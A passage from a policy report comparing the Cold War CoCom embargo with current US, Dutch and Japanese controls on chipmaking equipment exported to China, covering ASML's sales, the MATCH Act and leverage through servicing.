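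| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

Measuring a technology gap by first deliveries understates it when the country behind can build a few good machines but not many. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the Soviet gap in mainframes. It also suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world, which shipped more than 60 million in 1983.

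Estimates of the American lead in microelectronics as a whole disagree. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the Pentagon, using documents from a Soviet intelligence officer, calculated that the lead shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon was campaigning for stricter controls at the time, and a shrinking lead helped its case. But Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, wrote in 1978 that the lead in electronics was only two to five years. By all these estimates, the lead stayed at or above two years, the margin this report uses to judge the controls on China.

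It is much harder to say how much of that gap CoCom caused. Soviet agents and front companies got hold of a great deal that the embargo was supposed to stop. A US government paper sent out with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment acquired over about ten years. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was also obtaining some 700 embargoed products a year. Its engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept part of its product number. CoCom did narrow the legal route, but according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the Soviet Union got most of the militarily important technology through spying and illegal trade.

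Looking at technology that the Soviet Union bought openly can help separate the effects of denial from the failings of Soviet planning. In the 1970s it bought a complete factory from Japan to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in magnetically coated wire. The Japanese handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, along with extensive documentation. It could make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. One factory making an ageing product cannot settle the matter, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes similar trouble in the chemical industry, where Soviet plants bought Western equipment and remained dependent on Western help.

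Soviet managers had little reason to adopt new processes, because they were rewarded for meeting output quotas and a new process put the quota at risk. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already solved, and design institutes produced designs that factories could not build. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind during the 1980s even if it kept stealing technology.

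Denial probably made these weaknesses more damaging. Smugglers could deliver machines, but hardly the maker's engineers or a steady flow of spare parts. Cappiello (2010), a master's thesis on computer controls in the 1960s, concludes that Western restrictions and Soviet policy together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied the trade, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Nobody has convincingly estimated how many years the embargo alone set the Soviets back. If planning caused most of the Soviet lag, CoCom's record is weak evidence that controls would work on China, whose companies have been far better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology.

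### Two pipelines

In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went to NATO because it knew Britain would block the proposal in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Washington could not stop Italy or Japan from selling the pipe. The pipeline opened about a year late, and by then the Soviet Union had expanded its own pipe industry.

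The second attempt did more harm to the alliance. West European governments had agreed to help build a pipeline that would bring them Siberian gas. After Poland's communist rulers declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence. The extended ban covered the European manufacturers of the pipeline's turbines, which used rotors designed by General Electric.

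The allies treated the order as an attack on their sovereignty. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to direct its companies to fulfil their contracts, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to ship its compressors. Washington cut several of the companies off from American goods, but they shipped anyway.

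Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He cited an allied agreement to study tighter limits on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied joining any such agreement. By 1984, Soviet gas was flowing west through the new pipeline. American law had formally applied to the companies, but their own governments could order them to disobey it, and Reagan was unwilling to escalate a trade war inside NATO over the pipeline.

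### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, shipped eight computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The four largest sold for about $17 million in total. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state company, supplied controllers. The machines could cut the complex curves of a quiet submarine propeller, and CoCom's rules prohibited the sale. The Japanese exporters evaded the rules by telling their government that the machines were a simpler model. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests and changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment.

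An employee of the trading company that handled the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985, and it became a public scandal in 1987. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines too quiet for NATO to track. They may have exaggerated, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the chairman and president of its parent company resigned. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine and gave two of its employees suspended prison sentences. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and federal purchases from its parent, both for three years, and imposed matching penalties on the Kongsberg companies. Japan also raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to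 tighten enforcement and shorten the list of controlled goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

American pressure achieved much more in this case than it had in the pipeline dispute. Japan had agreed to the rule that Toshiba Machine broke, so it could punish the company without giving up any claim to decide its own trade policy. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the United States had demanded that Europeans obey a rule they had never accepted. Even so, the Toshiba Machine violation was caught only after three years, with the help of a whistleblower.

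### Why allies cooperated

Mastanduno argues in his 1992 book *Economic Containment* that CoCom depended on American leadership. It worked best when the United States kept the control list to goods of clear military value and held its own companies to the same rules as everyone else. It worked badly when Washington tried to damage the Soviet economy as a whole, or used trade to reward and punish Soviet behaviour. The 1960s and 1970s both fit this account. In the 1960s the list was short and discipline was fairly good. In the 1970s American companies filed about half of all exception requests, and other members began to ask for more.

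In *Coercive Cooperation*, also published in 1992, Lisa Martin studied 99 cases of economic sanctions and found that other countries were more likely to join when the leading country accepted real costs and worked through an international institution. Both steps make the leading country's commitment more credible. An ally that gives up sales wants to know that the leader will not drop the policy later or let its own companies take the business.

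A small example shows why that belief matters. Suppose an ally would lose 3 units of income by refusing a sale and would gain 5 units of security if the rival went without the product. The rival goes without only if every other supplier refuses too. The ally assigns this a probability *p*, which falls if anything makes the leader look unreliable. The ally's expected gain from refusing is 5*p*, so it refuses when *p* is above 0.6.

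The pipeline dispute fits Martin's argument. Reagan had ended an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, and he extended the grain agreement in the summer of 1982 while telling Europeans to give up their pipeline contracts. Suspicion had already grown after 1978, when President Carter denied the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, then reversed his decision after a French company won the contract. French and German officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment about unpredictable American policy, and some suspected that Washington delayed foreign applications to help American companies.

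Institutions also helped independently of American promises. When Moscow or Beijing asked for sensitive goods, Japan could point to the CoCom list and avoid presenting the refusal as its own choice.

Both theories are hard to test. Détente made the Soviet Union seem less threatening in the same years that American leadership weakened, and either could explain the loss of discipline. Martin's statistics have a similar problem, because governments may turn to institutions mainly when they already expect agreement. But under both theories, allies are more likely to leave if an American president trades controls away or exempts American companies from them.

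### Conditions then and now

Trade makes a coalition harder to sustain today than it was during the Cold War. The Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the example above, doubling the ally's loss from 3 to 6 raises the required probability to 6/5, which is impossible, so the ally would refuse the sale only if compensated or threatened.

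Today's suppliers also differ more than CoCom's members did in how much of a threat they perceive. Nearly all of CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union. Japan now has a territorial dispute with China and South Korea worries about provoking it, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from it. In the example, a smaller security gain has the same effect as a larger loss of trade.

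CoCom members had to watch machine-tool makers in several countries, any of which might undercut the others, as the French sales that tempted Toshiba showed. Officials now have fewer sellers to watch, because only a few companies make the most advanced chipmaking tools, but each of those sellers has more to lose. The chairman of SK hynix said of giving up China, "We won't be able to recover."

Faster technical progress makes export control lists harder to maintain. CoCom typically reviewed its lists every three or four years, and several generations of AI chip can appear in that time. Rapid progress can also help the side that is ahead. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western chip and built a production line for it, Western companies were making newer ones.

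### Why Wassenaar cannot replace it

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and it names no country as a target. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. EUV lithography machines are on the list, but the arrangement does not oblige the Netherlands to withhold them from China.

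Wassenaar and CoCom both made consensus the rule, but with different effects. In CoCom, a single member could stop another member's sale of a listed item. Wassenaar members have no such power, so the consensus rule mainly governs what goes on the list, and one objection leaves a new technology uncontrolled. Just Security reports that Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, which has kept emerging technologies off the list. Russia has also used the exchange of information to gather intelligence, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

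Removing Russia would end its vetoes, but the remaining members could still license whatever they liked. They would also have to agree on China as a target, which many of them have avoided. Members may go further than the common list under their own laws, as the United States has done extensively. Advocates of a new CoCom want to coordinate such national controls within a smaller group. Until such a group exists, Washington has to negotiate with each supplier separately, and Chinese buyers can stockpile during the talks.

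## How far have the Netherlands and Japan gone by agreement?

American officials began asking the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, according to *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. This was four years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to the whole of China. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine there.

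The October 2022 rules went much further, but the United States issued them alone, and ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling. One American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". After months of talks, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding, which TechHQ's *Chip war* dates to January 2023. The three governments have never published its terms, and CSIS still calls it a "reported" deal.

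### Two sets of rules

Japan announced its controls on 31 March 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They require a licence for 23 types of equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists 11 for depositing films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The lithography items include all immersion machines, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023), and the rules affect about ten companies.

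The Dutch controls cover fewer tools. From 1 September 2023 exporters needed a licence for a few kinds of deposition equipment and for lithography machines that met two numerical tests, set out in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order in the Dutch official gazette. One test concerns the smallest feature that the machine can print, which the order calculates as

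0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. A machine meets the test if the result is 45 nanometres or less. An immersion machine with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35 scores about 36. A dry machine, which has air instead of water under the lens, scores about 52 with an aperture of 0.93, so it needs no licence.

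The other test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, which exposes one layer several times. The 2023 order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which included ASML's three best immersion models but not the older NXT:1980i. The NXT:1980i can also make advanced chips, though less efficiently.

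The Netherlands closed part of this gap on 7 September 2024, when it extended licensing to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres. Since April 2025, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) has also required licences for more deposition and cleaning tools, some inspection equipment, software for optimising DUV patterns, and any modification that makes a controlled lithography machine at least 1% faster. In November 2025 the European Union added part of the Dutch list to its list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) shows that the older immersion machines remained under Dutch control alone.

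Dutch officials expected 24 licence applications at the start of the 2023 rule and 20 a year afterwards. For the 2024 extension, they expected nine at the start and then five a year, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). One licence can cover several machines, so the number of applications is a poor guide to how much equipment the government was prepared to approve.

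Both countries gave buyers a long warning in 2023. Japan began enforcing its controls almost four months after announcing them, and the Netherlands almost six months after. In 2024 the Dutch government brought its extension into force a day after publishing it. But the United States was already requiring licences for the NXT:1980i at some advanced Chinese factories, so other Chinese buyers had good reason to expect wider limits.

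### Offers, threats and neutral wording

Very little is public about what the United States offered in return. In the interview *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill that the Biden administration had built up by working with allies on Russia. The most concrete benefit came later, in December 2024, when Washington extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment from many countries but exempted 33 of them, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar country-wide controls of their own. South Korea got no exemption, though CSIS thought it might earn one by adopting equivalent rules. Washington can also threaten to withdraw the exemption.

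China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, also made threats, warning that Dutch alignment with Washington would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this."

Neither country's rules name China. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied coordinating with the United States and said that the controls were "not meant to target any one country". Japan's controls formally apply to every destination, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*. China is not on that list, so exports to China require the full procedure.

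In its order, the Dutch government justifies licensing on grounds of public security. It says that advanced chips can contribute to military systems and weapons of mass destruction, and that officials must be able to check who will use the equipment and for what. This justification follows the wording of European law, which lets a member state control goods outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights.

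Neutral wording gave Beijing less to object to, but it also affects how officials judge an application. American policy aims to keep China behind in AI, but Nishimura said Japan would keep shipping if buyers did not divert its exports to military use. An official who applied that test could approve equipment for a civilian chip factory, even if the factory's chips would go into AI data centres. The Dutch order gives officials more grounds to refuse, since it also mentions the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies.

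### Where the three systems differ

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the bipartisan US House Select Committee on the CCP, gives the most detailed account of the remaining differences. The committee favours much tighter controls, but it worked from sales data supplied by the five largest toolmakers. The table combines the report's findings with the Dutch orders and CSIS's survey of allied law, and describes the rules at the end of 2025.

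| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that need a licence | More than three dozen types used only for advanced production, for all of China | EUV, immersion DUV with overlay up to 2.40 nm, some deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | 23 types, including all immersion lithography |
| Destination | Names China | All countries outside the EU | All countries, with a simpler procedure for 42 |
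| Named companies | Entity List, covering nearly all American goods | No equivalent list | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Components | Also restricts supplies for Chinese toolmakers | Parts specially designed for controlled tools | No control aimed at Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing | Licence needed to support advanced production | No general control; licences for some parts, software and technology | No general control |
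| Staff | Citizens need a licence to support advanced production | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The committee says the Netherlands and Japan have also restricted some tools for particular users. CSIS found that no ally had imposed American-style controls on Chinese chip companies, "at least not publicly". Both accounts could be true if officials refuse certain buyers case by case.

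A chip factory, or fab, uses more than a hundred different tools to make one chip, and many of them work equally well for advanced and older chips. The United States restricts these general-purpose tools only for particular fabs. A restricted fab's sister company can still buy them, and the tools may then end up in the restricted fab, or the sister company's own fab may start making better chips than officials expected.

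American suppliers have also sold into this gap. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research cut its sales to Chinese companies already on American lists by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies on those lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. Many of these companies had not yet been listed when they placed their orders, and the committee suspects that some were standing in for listed companies.

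Servicing determines how long a fab can use the machines it already owns. The experts CNAS cites think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without outside help. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. Washington had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed, but most goods shipped from the Netherlands did not need American approval. The Dutch government has some control over servicing because it licenses specially designed parts for controlled machines and the technology needed to use them.

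A new machine does not produce good chips by itself. Engineers have to adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps until enough of the chips on each wafer work. Dutch and Japanese engineers can still help an advanced Chinese fab do this.

Controls on components affect the fab more slowly, through the Chinese toolmakers that hope to supply it. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, so a Chinese toolmaker with access to foreign parts has much less to invent. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that the agreement with the Dutch and Japanese would not restrict this trade.

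Germany matters because of the components it supplies. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that without it "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Another German company, Trumpf, makes the powerful lasers used in EUV machines. Dutch licensing covers these products once ASML has built them into a controlled machine, but the German government is responsible for direct sales from Germany to a Chinese toolmaker. The EU cannot order a member state to impose national controls, but it can add goods to its common list. Since November 2025, that list has required both Germany and the Netherlands to control the most precise immersion machines. The committee says that Chinese toolmakers lack optics of Zeiss's quality and are trying less efficient designs instead.

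Allied export rules don't cover goods that a country's companies make abroad, and Japan's experience shows why this matters. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could move production in the same way, although the American rule of December 2024 now covers many tools they make in other countries.

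### What China bought before the gaps closed

Before the controls, China got more than 60% of its imported chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, according to DigiTimes. The Financial Times found in Chinese customs data that total equipment imports rose 72%, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The timing strongly suggests stockpiling ahead of the allied rules, since Japanese licensing began in late July and Dutch licensing in September.

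The five largest toolmakers, which sell more than 80% of the world's chipmaking equipment, reported $38 billion in revenue from China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. TrendForce (2025), citing the committee's findings, reports that China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year, 42% of Lam's, 41% of KLA's, and 36% each for ASML and Applied Materials.

ASML's unit sales help separate controlled machines from uncontrolled ones.

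| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Dutch licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% | Newer models from September 2023, older ones from September 2024 |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% | Not required |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% | |

In 2024 ASML sold 418 lithography machines, about 247 of them to China. The best evidence that buyers used the gap in the Dutch rule is the change in which models they ordered. China's orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero after the Netherlands restricted them, while its orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies said they wanted the older model to make older chips, which is plausible because it can make those too.

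The Dutch rules cannot explain the whole increase, because China's share of dry machines, which never needed a licence, also rose sharply. Some buyers may have feared a later ban, but Chinese companies were also building a lot of capacity for older chips. Weak demand elsewhere raised China's share further. The committee's figures imply that the five toolmakers' sales outside China fell by about 13% between 2022 and 2024, from roughly $69 billion to $60 billion.

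China provided 24% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2025, down from 36% in 2024. Stockpiling should lead to a drop like this once buyers have stocked up, while steady demand would have kept sales near their 2024 level. But one quarter is too little to be sure, and the drop also came after the Dutch extended their export controls to older immersion machines. Some of the earlier buying was probably stockpiling, but China was still one of ASML's largest markets after the drop.

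Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers cut their sales to Chinese companies already on US lists by 56%, to $786 million, while sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. Some of the Chinese companies were on lists that restrict investment or military procurement rather than exports, and the committee did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. ASML's sales did not generally replace American ones, because no American firm makes comparable lithography machines. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers, so its gains are better evidence that allied sales undercut the controls.

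The United States also left gaps in its own controls. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has been on the Entity List since 2020, but under terms that let officials consider most equipment case by case. Two toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 149 of them. The committee thinks these were very probably for less advanced tools, a kind of sale it criticises allied companies for making.

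### Why the allies went no further

Existing law partly explains how far the Netherlands and Japan have gone. Both countries could add chipmaking tools to their control lists without new legislation, and Japan did so under a 1949 statute. Copying the rest of the American system would have been harder. European states have no export-control list of forbidden companies, so they have to use sanctions law to restrict a particular firm. Japan has such a list, but only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes. Allied controls on services apply only to weapons of mass destruction. The United States faced a similar limit and got around it in 2022, when BIS decided that helping to make advanced chips in China could count as support for such weapons.

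The allies could have tried a similar interpretation or asked their parliaments for new powers. CSIS therefore concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain their reluctance, and that enforcement capacity and political will also matter.

A lack of administrative capacity was probably not the main obstacle to the controls the Netherlands and Japan adopted. Dutch customs receives the licence applications, and officials expected about 25 a year under the 2023 and 2024 rules together, from a very small number of exporters. American-style controls would require more capacity, because officials would have to trace the owners of Chinese companies, monitor engineers abroad and find out what a fab is actually making. The committee has proposed lending American experts to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

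Both governments also kept the initial cost to industry low. The Dutch order described the controlled equipment as a small part of the affected companies' product range, and ASML did not expect the 2023 rule to change its revenue forecast for that year, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. Nishimura likewise expected only a limited effect on Japanese companies. Stricter controls would affect the general-purpose tools and servicing that bring in much more money from China. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, argued that if China were shut out, other countries would build the fabs and the outlook for 2030 would not change much. That may be true of new machines, but the income from servicing machines already in China would not move with the fabs.

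Park notes that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo also worried about provoking Beijing. American policy gives the Dutch and Japanese another reason for caution. CNAS supports the MATCH Act, the bill that would force allies to align their controls, but it calls the allies' frustration understandable because Washington wants them to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell some AI chips in China. If an ally expects the United States to loosen its rules, waiting looks sensible, because it can impose a control later but may never win back a customer it has turned away.

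## Can the United States compel its allies?

In October 2023 the United States began to require licences for some sales of the NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner made by the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands still let ASML sell it freely, and Chinese chipmakers were buying it in growing numbers. Washington claimed authority over the 1980i and the similar 1970i because they contain some American parts, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian account based on Reuters reporting.

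### One machine under American law

American export law can apply to a foreign machine because of its American parts. The seller needs American permission if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the machine's value, called the de minimis level. The level for goods bound for China is normally 25%, so a machine with modest American content is not covered. For the 1970i and 1980i, BIS set it at zero when the buyer was an advanced Chinese fab, so a single controlled American part was enough to require permission.

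The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers a foreign good if its maker used certain American software or know-how to produce it, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment was produced with such technology. Evertiq's *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* explains the 1980i restriction this way, although the 2023 rule itself was based on American parts.

The broadest version of the FDPR can apply to a machine because of the chips inside it. A scanner needs chips to run its sensors, motors and computers, and nearly every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment. Officials can therefore presume that the chips were made with American technology and claim authority over the whole scanner.

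If an advanced Chinese fab had ordered a 1980i in early 2024, ASML would have had to find out who would run the machine and what the fab made, apply to BIS for a licence, and hold the shipment until BIS answered. If BIS had refused, ASML could not have made the sale, even though Dutch law allowed it.

ASML would have risked severe penalties if it had shipped anyway. The Export Control Reform Act allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and prison terms of up to 20 years. BIS can also impose a civil fine of twice the value of the sale, and each machine sells for tens of millions of dollars. Its harshest penalty is to bar a company from trading in American goods. ASML could hardly survive that in its present form, because its subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego.

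Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American rule meant for their country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing, using wording that tportal says it took from the American regulations. Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure* reports that Beijing blamed American coercion, while the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted "for our safety". Both explanations may be right. The American rule exempted machines from a country that already controlled them, so the Dutch government also regained its licensing power by adopting the control.

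BIS turned this bargain into a general rule in December 2024, when it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries from its extended FDPR. The exemption depends on where a tool ships from, not the nationality of its maker. A single chip inside a tool shipped from any other country could be enough to bring it under American law.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would replace this open-ended exemption with a deadline. Three versions of the text show how far Congress has been willing to go: the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), and the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the replacement text that went before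 the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

| | Senate bill | House bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion DUV | All machines, for all of China | All machines, whatever their overlay | Covered through American control-list numbers |
| Chinese firms named | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | These five and ten others, mostly toolmakers | None directly; it cites a 2022 law that names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
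| Servicing at listed plants | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The procedure is much the same in all three. Within two or three months of the president's signature, American officials list the tools that China cannot yet make well enough or in large enough numbers, along with the Chinese plants that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. Meanwhile, diplomats ask the supplier countries to stop selling those tools anywhere in China and to stop supplying the listed plants with almost anything. If a country has not matched the American controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department brings its tools under American licensing, either directly or by restricting the American components in them. The department may lift these controls once the ally acts, but must restore them within 60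 days if officials find that the ally has weakened its own.

The Senate bill's test for Chinese self-sufficiency in a tool is quite strict. Chinese toolmakers must be able to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern, and an advanced chipmaker elsewhere must be as willing to use their tool as the market leader's. This keeps the controls fairly close to real chokepoints, although the bill also covers some listed tools, including immersion DUV, regardless of the test's result. All three texts exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, which matters to Samsung and SK hynix.

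The House texts would make it hard for an administration to avoid acting, because they would require American rules unless officials certify that every supplier country has matched the controls. Under the Senate bill, officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security, so a reluctant administration could avoid acting by withholding that certification. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes another limit on discretion, which is that a new subsidiary of a named Chinese firm would fall under the controls without officials having to assess it.

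### Where the bill stands

The House committee approved its version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026 (BillTrack50). Three months later, neither chamber had held a floor vote on the act as a standalone bill, according to TrendForce (2026). By then its supporters had turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In June the act's House sponsor filed it as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), said in July that Senate leaders would include the act in their defence bill. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the act, described the Senate version of it as stronger than the House committee's.

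The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reports. The vote was largely along party lines and covered all of defence policy, so it is weak evidence of how much support the MATCH Act has. On 12 November three House committee chairmen, including the heads of the foreign affairs and China committees, called on Congress to attach the act and three other export-control bills to the final package (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

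Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the package, removing the last obstacle among congressional leaders. Bloomberg's Eastland reported that the package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips. Her sources said the text had changed little, except that companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. As of 3 December, Congress had neither published the final package nor voted on it.

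The length of the deadline was therefore uncertain. If the president signed on 31 December 2026, 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and 240 days on 28 August. If each deadline were extended as far as its text allows, the American controls would follow by late August or late October, respectively. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, published in early December, reports a deadline of eight months for allies, which fits the House committee's 240 days.

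### How much ASML could lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. For 2025, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue at 33%, while Zhang puts it at 29.1%. The higher figure is probably China's share of machine sales, and the lower one its share of all sales, including servicing. In 2024, China likewise accounted for a larger share of equipment sales (about 40%) than of total revenue (36%).

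Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, has estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. That is too much for servicing alone, because 15% of 2025 revenue is about €4.9 billion, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of service revenue at risk as $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Dassen's figure makes sense if it includes lost sales of new machines. Since China accounts for 20% of sales, the MATCH Act would then affect about 70–75% of ASML's business there. The same article says that critics put total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which assumes that ASML loses nearly the whole market.

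Losing 15% of its revenue would hurt ASML but not threaten it, because it has no rival in EUV machines and has many customers building AI chips. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China for an even larger share of their revenue, according to the Hindustan Times article, and they have direct competitors.

Sources also differ on the number of machines in China. IO+ gives more than 300 DUV machines, and the Hindustan Times article cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other. But ASML sold about 247 lithography machines of all kinds to China in 2024 alone, so a total near 340 can hardly include ASML's dry machines. It most likely counts immersion scanners, the machines the MATCH Act targets.

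### Servicing as leverage

A ban on new machines would take years to limit the Chinese companies that have prepared for it. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, until late 2029. Withdrawing maintenance would work faster. IO+ expects yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, to decline within 12–18 months if ASML stops servicing the machines. Nobody has tried withdrawing maintenance from a whole country's fabs, and Chinese engineers could keep some machines running with parts from others.

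ASML's departure might also help China learn. Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, would probably take over the care of ASML's machines, according to a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times article. Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, take scanners apart and study their data. While ASML remains, Chinese fabs have a good reason not to do this, because they would risk a working production line.

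A licence requirement may therefore be more useful than a ban. American officials could allow routine repairs at a plant that makes chips for cars, refuse upgrades that raise output at an advanced fab, and threaten to stop the rest. A ban would end that discretion and the leverage that comes with it. How much servicing continues under a licence requirement depends on the standard officials apply, and the House committee's text is ambiguous about that standard. Its main clauses require a licence for servicing without directing officials to refuse one, but a later reporting clause seems to imply that the presumption of denial for equipment also covers servicing.

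ASML would also face legal risk in China. In 2026, China adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If an ASML engineer stayed home to obey American law, the company could be in violation of these decrees.

### The Dutch and European response

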